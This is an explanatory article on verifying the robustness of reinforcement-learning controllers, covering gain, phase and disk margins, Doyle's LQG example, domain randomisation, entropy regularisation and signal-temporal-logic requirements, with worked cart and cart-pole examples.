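# Checking the robustness of controllers trained by model-free reinforcement learning

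## Learned controllers and what a robustness bound is

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A training algorithm runs a candidate controller on a system, scores the result with a number called the reward, and adjusts the controller to increase that reward. In model-free reinforcement learning, the algorithm works only from recorded behaviour, without using the equations that govern the system. Engineers have used reinforcement learning on helicopters and many kinds of robot.

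A controller trained by model-free reinforcement learning suits its training environment, but the system it later runs on is never exactly the same. For example, the payload may be heavier, a motor may be worn, or a sensor may report late. Checking robustness means finding out how large the difference can become before the controlled system turns unstable or unsafe. Control engineers worked on this question long before neural networks. Their theory of robust control, developed from the late 1970s, answers it best for linear systems with known equations. A neural network is nonlinear, and the people who trained it may have no equations for the system it controls.

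### The feedback loop

The system under control, physical or simulated, is the plant. The trained function that chooses actions for it, usually a neural network, is the policy. Time runs in steps. At step k the plant has a state xₖ, a list of numbers that suffices to predict what it will do next (for a robot arm, the joint angles and their speeds). The policy receives an observation, which may be the whole state or a noisy part of it, and returns an action uₖ. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of methods for keeping robots out of danger, write what happens next as

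xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ)

where the disturbance dₖ stands for whatever the model fails to predict: wind, motor wear, plain modelling error. Plant and policy connected in this way form the closed loop. Each action changes the state, the new state changes the next observation, and that changes the next action, so a small error can grow as it goes round.

In reinforcement learning, the controller is called the "agent" and the plant is called the "environment" (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018, *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*). The agent receives a reward r(xₖ, uₖ) after each action. One run from a starting state to a stopping point is an episode, and the record of it is a rollout. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward per episode.

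A cart on a straight track makes a useful example, because one can work out everything about it by hand. Its state x is its distance in metres to the right of a target. At each step the policy commands a move u and the motor delivers b times that move, so xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + b·uₖ. In the nominal environment, the one used for training, b = 1. If the reward is −x² per step, the best policy is uₖ = −xₖ, which takes the cart to its target in a single step. Fit a different motor and keep the policy, and the closed loop becomes

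xₖ₊₁ = (1 − b)·xₖ.

Whether this still goes well depends on b, and the robustness question is how far b may move away from 1.

### Training from rollouts alone

Many model-free methods improve a policy by following a policy gradient. The best-known example is probably proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Their policy for simulated robots is a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. It outputs the mean of a normal distribution, and the algorithm draws the action from that distribution, so the robot tries slightly different actions in similar states.

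After a batch of steps the algorithm gives every action an advantage Â: how much better the following rewards turned out than a second learned function, the value function, had predicted for that state. It then changes the network's parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The direction of the change is the average over the batch of

∇ log π(u | x) · Â

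where π(u | x) is the probability that the policy assigns to action u in state x, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. The plant's equation f appears nowhere in this expression. That is what makes the method model-free.

PPO adds a way to reuse a batch for several updates without changing the policy too much. If ρ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, the algorithm maximises the average of min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â), with ε around 0.2, so moving ρ outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 does not raise the average. After these updates, it collects fresh rollouts and repeats the process. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. A very bad outcome on one task pulled the second score below zero.

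The clipping in PPO limits how fast the policy changes during training, but it doesn't protect the policy against changes in the plant. The PPO paper lists robustness among its aims, but there the word means that the algorithm succeeds on many problems without retuning, not that a trained policy still works after a motor wears.

Most of this training happens in simulators, and a simulator is a model of the plant. Venkataraman and Seiler still call the result model-free, because the algorithm builds the controller from data without directly using the information inside the model. They admit the boundary is blurred, since "model-based" designs often take their equations from measured data too.

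"Model-free" describes how a controller is trained and doesn't limit how it can be checked afterwards. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a safety component with PPO, without using equations for the plant, and then gave a safety test that uses the matrices of a linear plant. When no such equations are available, the checker has only rollouts. A simulator can easily produce thousands of them, but they are evidence about the hardware only to the extent that the simulator matches it.

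### Stability, safety and performance

A closed loop is stable if its state stays close to a desired state or converges to it. It is safe if the state never enters a forbidden region, the failure set. Its performance is the reward it collects. A policy can have any one of these properties without the others, though people often confuse them.

Suppose the cart always starts at x = 1 and everything to the left of x = −0.5 is forbidden. With a strong motor, b = 1.6, it visits 1, −0.6, 0.36, −0.22 and so on. The loop is stable because the positions converge to the target, but it is unsafe because the first move lands in the forbidden zone. With a weak motor wired backwards, b = −0.1, the cart moves slowly away from the target, to 1.1, then 1.21 and so on. This loop is safe because the cart never enters the forbidden zone, but it is unstable because the cart never settles. Hsu and colleagues point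 out that, in general, neither property guarantees the other, although a stability proof can help show safety. If the proof establishes a region that the state cannot leave, and that region does not overlap the failure set, the loop is safe from any start inside the region.

Reward is a poor measure of either. With b = 0.4 the cart visits 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 and so on. The squared distances are the same as with b = 1.6, so both carts collect the same total reward, about −1.56, but only one breaks the safety requirement. The reward can include a penalty for violations. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) places this approach at the lowest of three levels of safety, where training only encourages the controller to meet a constraint. At the second level the constraint holds with a stated probability, and at the third it always holds. A penalty can fail to prevent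 violations because training maximises average reward. For example, a policy that earns 100 in an ordinary episode, loses 1,000 in a crash and crashes once in a hundred episodes averages 89, which is more than a policy that earns 80 and never crashes.

Safety also depends on what will happen next. Hsu and colleagues note that a drone that has not yet hit anything is already unsafe if it is flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a robot that stays switched off is safe.

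Robustness means keeping one of these properties when the environment changes, so a robustness claim must specify which property. The cart remains stable for any b between 0 and 2, but it remains safe only up to b = 1.5 when it starts at x = 1, and only up to b = 1.25 when it starts at x = 2. A safety claim must therefore also specify the starting states. Optimality in the nominal environment does not ensure any tolerance to change, since some optimal controllers lose stability when the plant changes by well under one per cent.

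### Worst-case and statistical bounds

A robustness claim covers a collection of environments, called the uncertainty set. One way to support it is to prove that the property holds for every member, which gives a worst-case bound. For example, if a motor's b is between 0.7 and 1.3, then 1 − b lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so the distance to the target shrinks by at least 70% per step, and a cart that starts at x = 1 never gets further left than −0.3. For a general plant, Hsu and colleagues require xₖ to stay outside the failure set at all times, for all disturbances in a bounded set.

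The proof needed the plant's equation, and it doesn't cover a cart with b = 1.4, even though that cart is safe. Controllers designed for the worst case also tend to be cautious, and Brunke and colleagues observe that they usually perform poorly because they guard against combinations of unfavorable conditions that may never occur.

The other way is to test. Let a factory produce carts whose b varies at random, draw some of them, and record a rollout of each. The quantity of interest is now the violation probability, the chance that a new rollout breaks the safety requirement. Nobody can read it off a finite sample exactly, but one can bound it. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating policies whose inner workings the evaluator cannot inspect, uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities. If N independent episodes give an average score μ̂, and scores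 span a range R, then with confidence 1 − δ the true mean μ satisfies

μ ≥ μ̂ − R·√(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

If a safe episode scores 1 and an unsafe one scores 0, μ is the probability of a safe episode. (With an ordinary performance score, the formula bounds only the average, which can be good even if some episodes are disasters.) If every test episode is safe, the lower bound on the safety probability at 95% confidence is 0.61 after ten episodes and 0.988 after 10,000, the number that *CORE-RL* runs for each combination of policy and perturbation. After one episode, the bound is −0.22, which is correct but called vacuous because a probability can never be below 0.

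A robustness bound involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The violation probability is about future rollouts, while the confidence is about the test. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) formulates confidence as a probability over the draw of the evaluation sample. If many teams each drew their own sample and computed a 95% bound, at most about one in twenty of those bounds would be false, and no team could tell from its own data whether its bound was one of them.

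The appropriate kind of bound depends mostly on the stakes. Hsu and colleagues accept a probabilistic guarantee for a robot vacuum cleaner. They are warier of one for cars, because a statistical assessment can miss the rare events that matter, and because a tolerated failure rate above zero permits catastrophes even when every assumption holds. A worst-case bound permits none, as long as the real plant belongs to the uncertainty set. Both guarantees are conditional, since the worst-case one assumes limits on what can vary and the statistical one assumes that tests resemble deployment. Hsu and colleagues therefore reject the complaint that such work aims for "absolute safety".

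### Sound bounds, estimates and direction

A bound is sound if the true value provably lies on the stated side of it whenever the assumptions hold (for a statistical bound, with the stated confidence). An estimate should be near the true value but may fall on either side of it. If 97 of 100 test episodes are safe, 0.97 is an estimate of the safety probability. The Hoeffding lower bound from the same data, at 95% confidence, is 0.85. Sharper bounds exist for pass-or-fail results. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), which studies policies that imitate demonstrations, uses one that falls below the true success rate by as little as possible. Any sound lower bound will still be below 0.97 here, because it has to hold with the stated confidence.

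An estimate that agrees well with data is still not a bound. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in physical machines, warns that small tracking errors do not prove a model valid. A proof covers only the system described in its premises. The certificate of Yin and colleagues, for example, requires a numerical solver inside their safety component to run until it converges, although about ten iterations gave good results in their experiments.

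A bound's direction matters as much as its soundness. A lower bound of 0.85 on the probability of staying safe is equivalent to an upper bound of 0.15 on the probability of a violation. An upper bound on the probability of staying safe could be just as sound, but it would not guarantee any minimum level of safety.

A policy's tolerance is the largest change under which it stays safe. A proof can bound the tolerance from below. The algebra above showed that the cart is safe for every change in b up to 0.3, so its tolerance is at least 0.3. Searching for failures can bound it from above, since a single failed rollout at b = 1.6 shows that the tolerance is below 0.6. The true value is 0.5. A search that finds no failures gives no bound unless we know more about how thorough it was. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) accordingly treats finding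 a failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks.

### Where the learned policy sits

In the simplest arrangement, the learned policy is the whole controller. Its actions go straight to the motors, and any guarantee has to be about the network in closed loop with the plant.

Alternatively, the policy can propose actions to a safety filter, which passes the safe ones and replaces the rest. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter as a fallback policy that can keep the plant safe, a monitor that checks each proposed action, and a rule for when to intervene. The proposing policy then need not be reliable. The filter must be checked instead, including whether it still distinguishes safe from unsafe actions when the plant changes.

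Reinforcement learning can also produce the filter, by learning a safety value function. Unlike the value function in PPO, this function gives the smallest signed distance to the failure set that the system would reach from each state under the best possible control. If the value is negative, no control can prevent a violation, so its sign can serve as the monitor. Computing the function exactly on a grid becomes impractical as the number of state dimensions grows. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at six dimensions and list model-free methods with published results on as many as 112. The learned function is only an estimate, and if it is positive where the true value is negative, the filter allows an action that makes a violation unavoidable. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and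 Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) notes that learned models of this kind may not be strictly safe and therefore adds a separate verification step.

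## Why a policy with a high reward can be fragile

The cart's policy is optimal and tolerates large changes in the cart's motor, but some optimal policies lose stability when the plant changes by less than 0.1%. Reinforcement learning can also find these fragile policies, because the reward depends only on what happens in the training environment. Control engineers measure this tolerance with stability margins.

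### Gain, phase and disk margins

Suppose something between the policy and the plant multiplies every action by a factor g. In the nominal loop, g = 1. The gain margin is the range of positive g around 1 for which the loop stays stable. For the cart, g has the same effect as the motor constant b, so the gain margin is [0, 2].

A plant can also respond late. Delaying a sine wave shifts its phase, which is measured in degrees, with 360° for a full cycle. The phase margin is the shift at which the loop becomes unstable while the gain keeps its nominal value. For the cart, it is 60°. If the policy acts on positions that are one step old, the cart repeats the positions 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and never settles. This cycle takes six steps, so a delay of one step shifts the phase by a sixth of 360°, which equals the phase margin.

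Real plants differ from their models in gain and phase at once, but the gain margin and the phase margin each test only one of these. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, give an example of a loop with a gain margin of [0.2, 2.1] and a phase margin of 45°. These margins meet the usual requirements, yet a small combined change in gain and phase makes the loop unstable. They explain that older controllers, designed by hand from graphs, rarely had enough adjustable parts to have this problem. Reinforcement learning is an automated search over a rich class of controllers, and such a search can improve both margins while reducing the loop's tolerance to combined changes.

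The disk margin covers combined changes in gain and phase, which it represents as the size and angle of a complex number g. Venkataraman and Seiler express the margin as a number m of at least 1. The loop stays stable for every g inside the disk whose diameter runs along the real axis from 1/m to m, so m = 1 means no tolerance.

For a linear loop, let L(ω) be the combined response of policy and plant to a sine wave of frequency ω. The loop is on the edge of instability when 1 + g·L(ω) = 0 at some frequency. With S = 1/(1 + L) and T = 1 − S, Seiler and colleagues show that the largest safe disk follows from

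α = 1 / max |½(S(ω) − T(ω))|,  m = (2 + α)/(2 − α)

where the maximum runs over all frequencies. That maximum is an H-infinity norm, the largest factor by which a stable linear system amplifies the amplitude of a sine wave of any frequency. For the cart it is 1.5, so α = 2/3 and m = 2.

### Full state feedback and Doyle's counterexample

A standard control problem has a linear plant and a quadratic cost, which is a weighted sum of the squared states and actions. The reward is the negative of this cost. If the controller can measure the whole state, the optimal controller is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which multiplies the state by fixed gains.

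This controller has guaranteed margins. In continuous time, the loop tolerates any increase in gain, a reduction of at least 50%, and a phase shift of at least 60° in each input channel (Postlethwaite, 2000, *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*). Discrete-time controllers approach these figures as the sampling gets faster.

A plant with one state shows where the guarantee comes from. Let a deviation x grow by itself at rate a, and let the action push it back: dx/dt = a·x + u, with u = −k·x. For the cost q·x² + u², the optimal gain is

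k = a + √(a² + q).

The square root is larger than a, so k is more than twice a. Half the optimal gain therefore still overcomes the growth, and a higher gain only brings the state back faster. With several states, the same guarantee holds because the optimal loop keeps |1 + L(ω)| at 1 or above at every frequency, so g·L(ω) cannot equal −1 for any real g above one half.

Many policies receive only a noisy measurement of part of the state. If the noise is Gaussian, this is the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem. The optimal controller estimates the state with a Kalman filter and applies the LQR gains to the estimate. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that this controller has no guaranteed stability margins, unlike LQR with the full state.

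Doyle's plant is a chain of two identical unstable parts. The action drives the second part, the second part drives the first, and the sensor measures only the first. In the sampled version that Venkataraman and Seiler use, an uncorrected deviation in either part grows by 10.5% every tenth of a second. A random disturbance pushes both parts at once. The cost per step is 1,000 times the square of the sum of the two parts' states, plus the square of the action.

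The weak point is the estimator, which at each step predicts the next state from its previous estimate and the action just sent, then corrects the prediction using the new measurement. The prediction assumes an actuator of nominal strength. If the real actuator is stronger, the estimate is wrong by an amount that depends on the action. The controller then computes its next action from the wrong estimate, so the error affects later actions and estimates. Full state feedback avoids this because it contains no prediction and responds to the actual effect of the last action.

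For Doyle's plant in continuous time, one can write down how little error the loop accepts. Let q be the weight on the state cost and σ the strength of the disturbance, and set c = 2 + √(4 + q) and e = 2 + √(4 + σ). The loop can be stable only if

1 − (c + e − 4)/(2ce) < g < 1 + 1/(ce).

With q and σ both at 1,000, c and e are about 33.7, and g must lie between 0.972 and 1.0009. As q and σ approach zero, the upper limit rises only to 1.0625, so no choice of q and σ keeps the loop stable when the actuator is 7% too strong.

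Venkataraman and Seiler computed the margins of the optimal controller for the sampled version. The gain margin is [0.9802, 1.0007], the phase margin is 0.070 degrees and m is 1.0007. An actuator 0.1% stronger or 2% weaker than nominal makes the loop unstable.

### Policy search on the same plant

The optimal controller uses the plant's equations directly. Venkataraman and Seiler then asked whether a policy found by search would be just as fragile. Their policy is a small linear system that keeps two numbers in memory. Four adjustable parameters determine how it updates those numbers from the measurement and computes an action. It contains no copy of the plant's equations.

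The search drew 30,000 random starting points for the four parameters and took 100 gradient steps towards higher reward from each. The best policy had a cost 8.3% above the optimum, a gain margin of [0.9633, 1.0109], a phase margin of 0.331 degrees and an m of 1.009. These figures are slightly better than the optimal controller's, but an increase of about 1% in the plant's gain would still make the system unstable. More searching would not help, because with enough data the search converges to the optimal controller, which is even more fragile.

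Such a policy, if trained in simulation, might fail on its first day on hardware. Training on the hardware would not remove the problem, because the plant's behaviour can drift over time. Venkataraman and Seiler also consider a company that trains a policy on one robot and installs it on every robot of that type, where manufacturing differences alone could exceed the margin.

Doyle's plant is unstable, but its instability does not cause the small margins. A second example uses a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, with a slow whole-body motion at 1 radian per second and a lightly damped vibration at 10 radians per second. The optimal controller has m = 1.0091. In this example, the searched policies stored three numbers in memory, one fewer than the optimal controller, so the search could not have reached the optimum however long it ran.

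The policies were still fragile, but to different degrees. Over 25 repetitions of the search, their costs ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0085, against an optimum of 0.0072, and their disk margins ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31. The least robust policy therefore tolerated gain changes of little more than 1%, and the most robust tolerated about 30%. Their costs differed by at most 13%, so a developer who saw only the reward could not have told which policy was more robust.

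### Disturbances and model errors in training

In Doyle's example, adding stronger random disturbances during training makes the margins smaller, even though the aim is to teach the policy to cope with the unexpected. A disturbance enters from outside the loop, and its size does not depend on the policy's actions. An error in the plant's gain multiplies those actions, so its effect grows with them and returns to the policy through the measurements.

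Adding a random push to every move of the cart doesn't change the best policy, which remains uₖ = −xₖ however strong the pushes are. If the motor constant b is instead drawn at random between 0.6 and 1.4 for each rollout, the best policy becomes roughly uₖ = −0.95xₖ. This policy stays stable up to b = 2.1 rather than 2, but after the first move it leaves the nominal cart at 5% of its starting distance from the target.

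On Doyle's plant, stronger disturbances make the controller more fragile because they change the optimal estimator. When the state moves less predictably, the estimator relies less on its own prediction and corrects more strongly towards each measurement. In the formula above, e grows with σ, which reduces the permitted increase in gain, 1/(ce). Raising σ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cuts the permitted increase from 0.09% to 0.003%.

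However, if the disturbance acts only at the actuator rather than on both states, assuming a very strong disturbance restores the margins of full state feedback on this same plant. Engineers call this technique loop transfer recovery and use the plant's equations to apply it. It doesn't justify adding noise wherever a simulator allows it.

Venkataraman and Seiler instead include model error in training. They multiply the action by 1 + δ before it reaches the plant, with δ drawn uniformly between −β and β, and maximise the reward averaged over these draws and the noise. For a plant with several inputs, each input gets its own independent δ. The method needs no equations and works in simulation or on hardware. On both examples they tried β from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1, with 20 repetitions per level on Doyle's plant and 25 on the aircraft. As β increased, the disk margin rose and the reward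 fell, so a designer can use β to give up some reward for more tolerance to model error.

Changing the reward can have a similar but less predictable effect. In Doyle's example, increasing the penalty on the state seems like a way to get tighter control, but it shrinks the margins further, while reducing the penalty enlarges them.

Sampling model errors should help because if a policy makes one of the sampled plants unstable, its cost on that plant grows without limit over a long rollout, and the average cost grows with it. But the average doesn't measure how the policy performs on plants outside the sample. β is a training setting, not a proven margin, so someone still has to check the finished policy.

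Training over a range of plants is now widely called domain randomisation, and recent theory covers some linear cases. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds one full-state controller for many plants, and proves that every iteration keeps the loop stable and lowers the average cost. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) proves convergence for policies that use a finite stretch of past data. Domain randomisation keeps one plant for the whole run. Redrawing the variation at every time step instead gives robustness mainly in an average sense, according to *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025).

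Implementation details can reduce how strongly training favours stabilising controllers. The algorithm in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) leaves a sampled plant out of the update whenever the current controller fails to stabilise it, because the gradient would be infinite. The algorithm converged in numerical experiments with small steps, but it has no formal guarantee of convergence.

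### From four parameters to a neural network

The policies in these examples are linear and have four or six parameters. Venkataraman and Seiler chose the search region for the aircraft partly by trial and error. To avoid running many simulations, they computed every reward and gradient exactly from the plant's equations. They used the same equations to compute the margins, which can also be estimated from data. Their examples prove that a high reward does not imply a usable margin, but they don't show how often a neural network trained with PPO ends up this fragile. For a nonlinear policy, these margins describe only small movements around one operating point.

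Training from real rollouts would probably go differently. *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?* (2022) proves that gradient estimates become noisy when the closed loop is close to instability. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the extra control cost of any algorithm that learns a stabilising linear controller from a fixed set of recorded data. For variants of Doyle's plant, the bound shows that fragile control problems can also require a lot of data. Giving the policy a stack of past observations, a common practical fix, does not avoid this bound.

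So a real training run on a plant like Doyle's may never come near the fragile optimum. But a suboptimal policy can also be fragile. The aircraft policies were up to 18% worse than optimal, and some of them still had almost no margin. Lee and colleagues also point to earlier work on systems that no controller can make robust, so changing the training would not help with those.

### Neglected dynamics

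The guarantee for full state feedback covers only the states in the model, and real plants contain faster processes that the model leaves out. Measuring every state in the model may therefore not be enough to make a controller robust. *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of such an omission on an electric motor. The controller receives two measured states, angle and speed, but not a third, the delay in the motor's electrical circuit. The time constant τ of this third state measures how slow it is, on a scale where the motor's main time constant is 1.

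One study compared two ways of learning a linear controller from the same kind of data. The model-free method estimates how much future cost follows from each state and action, picks the gains that minimise the estimate, and repeats. The model-based method fits a two-state linear model once and computes the LQR gains from it. To make the comparison fair, the study raised the penalty on control effort until each loop met the same stability margins, including |1 + L| of at least 0.59 at all frequencies. It then measured the rise time, the time the motor angle takes to go from 10% to 90% of a commanded change. A longer rise time means the controller had to respond more slowly to keep its margins.

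| Neglected time constant τ | Rise time, model-free | Rise time, model-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 2.97 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 5.14 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 23.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 54.2 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 71.9 | 2.15 |

The model-free and model-based methods perform equally well when no process is neglected. Neglecting a process a hundred times faster than the motor makes the model-free controller more than 13 times slower and the model-based one about 1.4 times slower.

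The gap between model-free and model-based methods depends heavily on signal processing. Svedlund and Lennartson (2025), in *Robust Linear Quadratic Reinforcement Learning by Filtering*, found that the two perform similarly with filtering. Their extended abstract *Robust Linear Quadratic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes low-pass filters, which remove fast changes from the states and control signals, and reports that the filtered model-free method was sometimes slightly better. Svedlund and colleagues still prefer the model-based method, partly because the filtered model-free one still became unstable at some settings of the control penalty, with stable settings in between.

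The table shows that measuring every state in the model does not protect against what the model omits, and that a learning method can be much more sensitive to the omission than the classical design it imitates. It is not evidence that neural policies are 30 times worse than model-based ones, because both learned controllers in the table are linear. The 2026 paper also trains deep reinforcement learning policies, on an electric car, but compares them on energy use and the amount of data they need, not on stability margins.

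### Entropy regularisation

Some training methods seem to produce tolerance as a side effect. Entropy-regularised methods, such as the widely used soft actor-critic (SAC), add the policy's entropy to the reward, multiplied by a weight called the temperature. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choice of actions is. Developers mostly use the entropy term to make a policy explore during training. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies how the term affects the finished policy when the reward also includes a penalty for entering the failure set.

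Their explanation starts by counting the safe actions in each state. If a state has n safe actions, a policy that never takes an unsafe one can have an entropy of at most ln n. On a grid with four possible moves, the limit is 1.39 in open space and 1.10 beside a cliff, where one move is fatal. A policy rewarded for entropy along its whole path therefore does better by keeping away from the cliff, and it takes a wider detour at higher temperatures.

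The idea was tested with SAC on two simulated robots, trained without external noise. In the tests, the policy always took its most likely action, with uniform random noise added to it, for 100 episodes at each temperature. In one task, a pendulum earns more reward the closer it leans to 40°, but its motor is too weak to recover from that angle, and it fails beyond 90°. At higher temperatures, the policy held the pendulum closer to upright and survived considerably stronger noise. A one-legged hopping robot also tolerated more noise, but its gait was slower. At high temperatures, some training runs produced a robot that stood still and collected the reward for not falling.

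The penalty for failure has to rise with the temperature. Otherwise, the entropy bonus eventually outweighs the penalty and the policy becomes less safe. Massiani and colleagues prove that, at any given temperature, a large enough penalty makes the policy's most likely actions safe in the noise-free plant. They do not prove that the policy tolerates noise. The evidence for that comes from the experiments and the counting argument.

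The noise in those experiments is also an external disturbance. It adds to the action, whereas the factor g in the definition of the gain margin multiplies it. A policy that stays far from the failure set has room for a disturbance, but Doyle's loop would still become unstable if the actuator were 0.1% too strong, and an unstable loop eventually reaches the failure set from any distance.

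## Writing down the claim to be checked

A policy that tolerates strong noise may still fail when its actuator is slightly too strong, so "robust" is too vague to test. Before running any test, the checker has to decide what the policy must do, in which environments, and how often it may fail there.

A cart-pole example with invented figures illustrates these choices. A pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and a policy pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. An episode lasts 250 steps of 0.02 seconds, or five seconds. It starts with the cart at rest and the pole at a random angle, uniform between −3° and 3° from vertical. The pole must never lean more than 12°. Training used a 0.10 kg pole, but the poles in use weigh from 0.05 to 0.20 kg. The starting angle and sensor noise vary between rollouts.

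### The requirement as a number

A rollout either meets the requirement or breaks it, but a number carries more information than a yes or no. If θₖ is the pole's angle at step k, a suitable number is

ρ = min (12° − |θₖ|), over k = 0, 1, …, 250.

If the pole's largest lean during a rollout is 7.5°, ρ = 4.5°. If it is 14°, ρ = −2°. A negative value means that the rollout broke the requirement, and its size shows by how much.

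Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on signals that change over time, provides such a number for more complicated requirements too, called the robustness value. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses STL because rewards cannot directly express some requirements, such as that a vehicle must stop within the next three seconds. The robustness value of a simple condition is the signal's distance from the limit, so |θ| < 12° has the value 12° − |θ|. "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Always" takes the lowest value over a stretch of time, and "eventually" takes the highest.

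These rules can be nested. Suppose the pole must come within 1° of vertical at some point in the first 100 steps and stay there for another 50. Each possible starting step has a lowest value of 1° − |θ| over the following 50 steps, and ρ is the highest of these values. Checking this requirement can take 150 steps, so a 120-step rollout may be too short. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) gives the general rule that a rollout should be at least as long as the largest sum of the time limits of nested operators.

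The robustness value ρ can mislead in several ways. If the cart must also stay within 2.4 metres of the centre, taking the smaller of 12° − |θ| and 2.4 m − |x| means comparing degrees with metres. Dividing each by its limit solves this, but the scaling then affects which rollouts look like near misses, though not which ones fail. In discrete time, "always" covers only the sampled steps, so ρ misses a violation between two samples. Despite its name, the robustness value describes a single rollout. A value of 4.5° with the nominal pole doesn't show how much heavier the pole could get before the policy drops it.

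The requirement includes the starting states, as in the earlier cart example, and the length of the rollout. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025), which presents a method for adapting a safe policy to a new task, treats the robustness value of a fixed-length episode as a random variable whose distribution depends on the starting states, the environment and the policy. The violation probability is the probability that this value is negative. A longer episode gives the pole more time to fall. If each five-second stretch carried an independent 1% risk of a fall, the pole would almost certainly fall within an hour, or 720 stretches.

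### What may differ from the nominal environment

The simplest uncertainty set is a range for each physical parameter. In their cart-pole tests, Zhang and colleagues vary the mass of the cart, the mass and length of the pole, and the force of each push. With suitable parameters, ranges can also represent wind, steering errors or sensor errors. They can't represent effects the simulator has no parameter for, such as bending in a pole that it models as rigid. Varying one parameter at a time also misses combinations, such as a heavy pole with a weak motor.

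Unmodelled effects need a different description. Control engineers collect them in a block Δ, about which they assume only a bound. Suppose the block receives the policy's action v and produces an error w, so that the plant receives v + w. The block has a gain of at most α if

∫ w² dt ≤ α² ∫ v² dt

from the start of the run to any later time. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) uses a bound of this kind. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) lists actuator saturation, time delay and unmodelled dynamics among the effects that such a block can represent.

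A single number for the gain is often too crude, as delay illustrates. For a sine wave of frequency ω, a delay of τ seconds produces an error 2·|sin(ωτ/2)| times as large as the action. If the cart's motor responds one step late, τ is 0.02 seconds and the error is 2% at 1 radian per second, 20% at 10, and 200% at 157. A single bound that covers all frequencies must be α = 2. But that bound also allows the block w = −v, which cancels every push, and no policy can balance a pole without pushing. The usual remedy is a bound that depends on frequency, strict for slow signals and loose for fast ones. The 2020 paper allows for this by attaching a filter to the block's signals.

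A bounded-gain block covers the unknown effects only at its place in the loop. If a policy reads several sensors, a block at the motor doesn't cover a delay in one of them. The block also allows many systems that behave unlike any real motor, so a worst-case result over all of them can be pessimistic.

A limit on the size of external disturbances covers the effects of weather and of contact with people or objects, such as gusts and knocks. It doesn't cover errors that grow with the action, such as the stronger actuator in Doyle's example. Some papers use "disturbance" more broadly. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of more than sixty test tasks, classifies a change in friction as an external disturbance and a change in the robot's own body as an internal shift.

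Observation error, which represents noisy, biased or delayed sensors, changes what the policy receives but not the plant. In a test, ρ should be computed from the true angle, because a sensor that reads 2° too low would report 11° when the pole is at 13°.

Gu and colleagues distinguish random from adversarial errors in observations, actions or the plant. The difference is large even when both have the same size limit. An adversary allowed to shift the measured angle by up to 1° can shift it by 1° in the same direction at all 250 steps. A badly mounted sensor will produce this kind of constant error, but independent random noise within the same limit almost never will.

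The checker also has to decide how often the change can happen. A pole's mass stays the same for the whole episode, while wind can change at every step.

The last common type of set is a ball of probability distributions. In a random environment, an action taken in a given state can lead to several next states, each with some probability. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) lets these probabilities differ from the nominal ones by up to a fixed budget, under a chosen measure of distance. One measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a gripper nominally drops 1% of parts, a budget of 0.02 covers grippers that drop up to 3%.

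Such a ball represents changes in how often random events occur, but it can miss a physical change in a simulator without randomness. For example, making a pole slightly heavier slightly changes the next state. The total variation between two different certain outcomes is 1, the maximum, however close together they are. Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it accounts for how far apart the outcomes are.

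Many of these models also let the probabilities in each state vary independently of those in other states. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that this assumption, called rectangularity, makes it possible to compute optimal policies efficiently. In the cart-pole example, the assumption would allow a pole that is heavy when it leans left and light when it leans right. No real pole behaves this way, so a policy that guards against it is more cautious than it needs to be.

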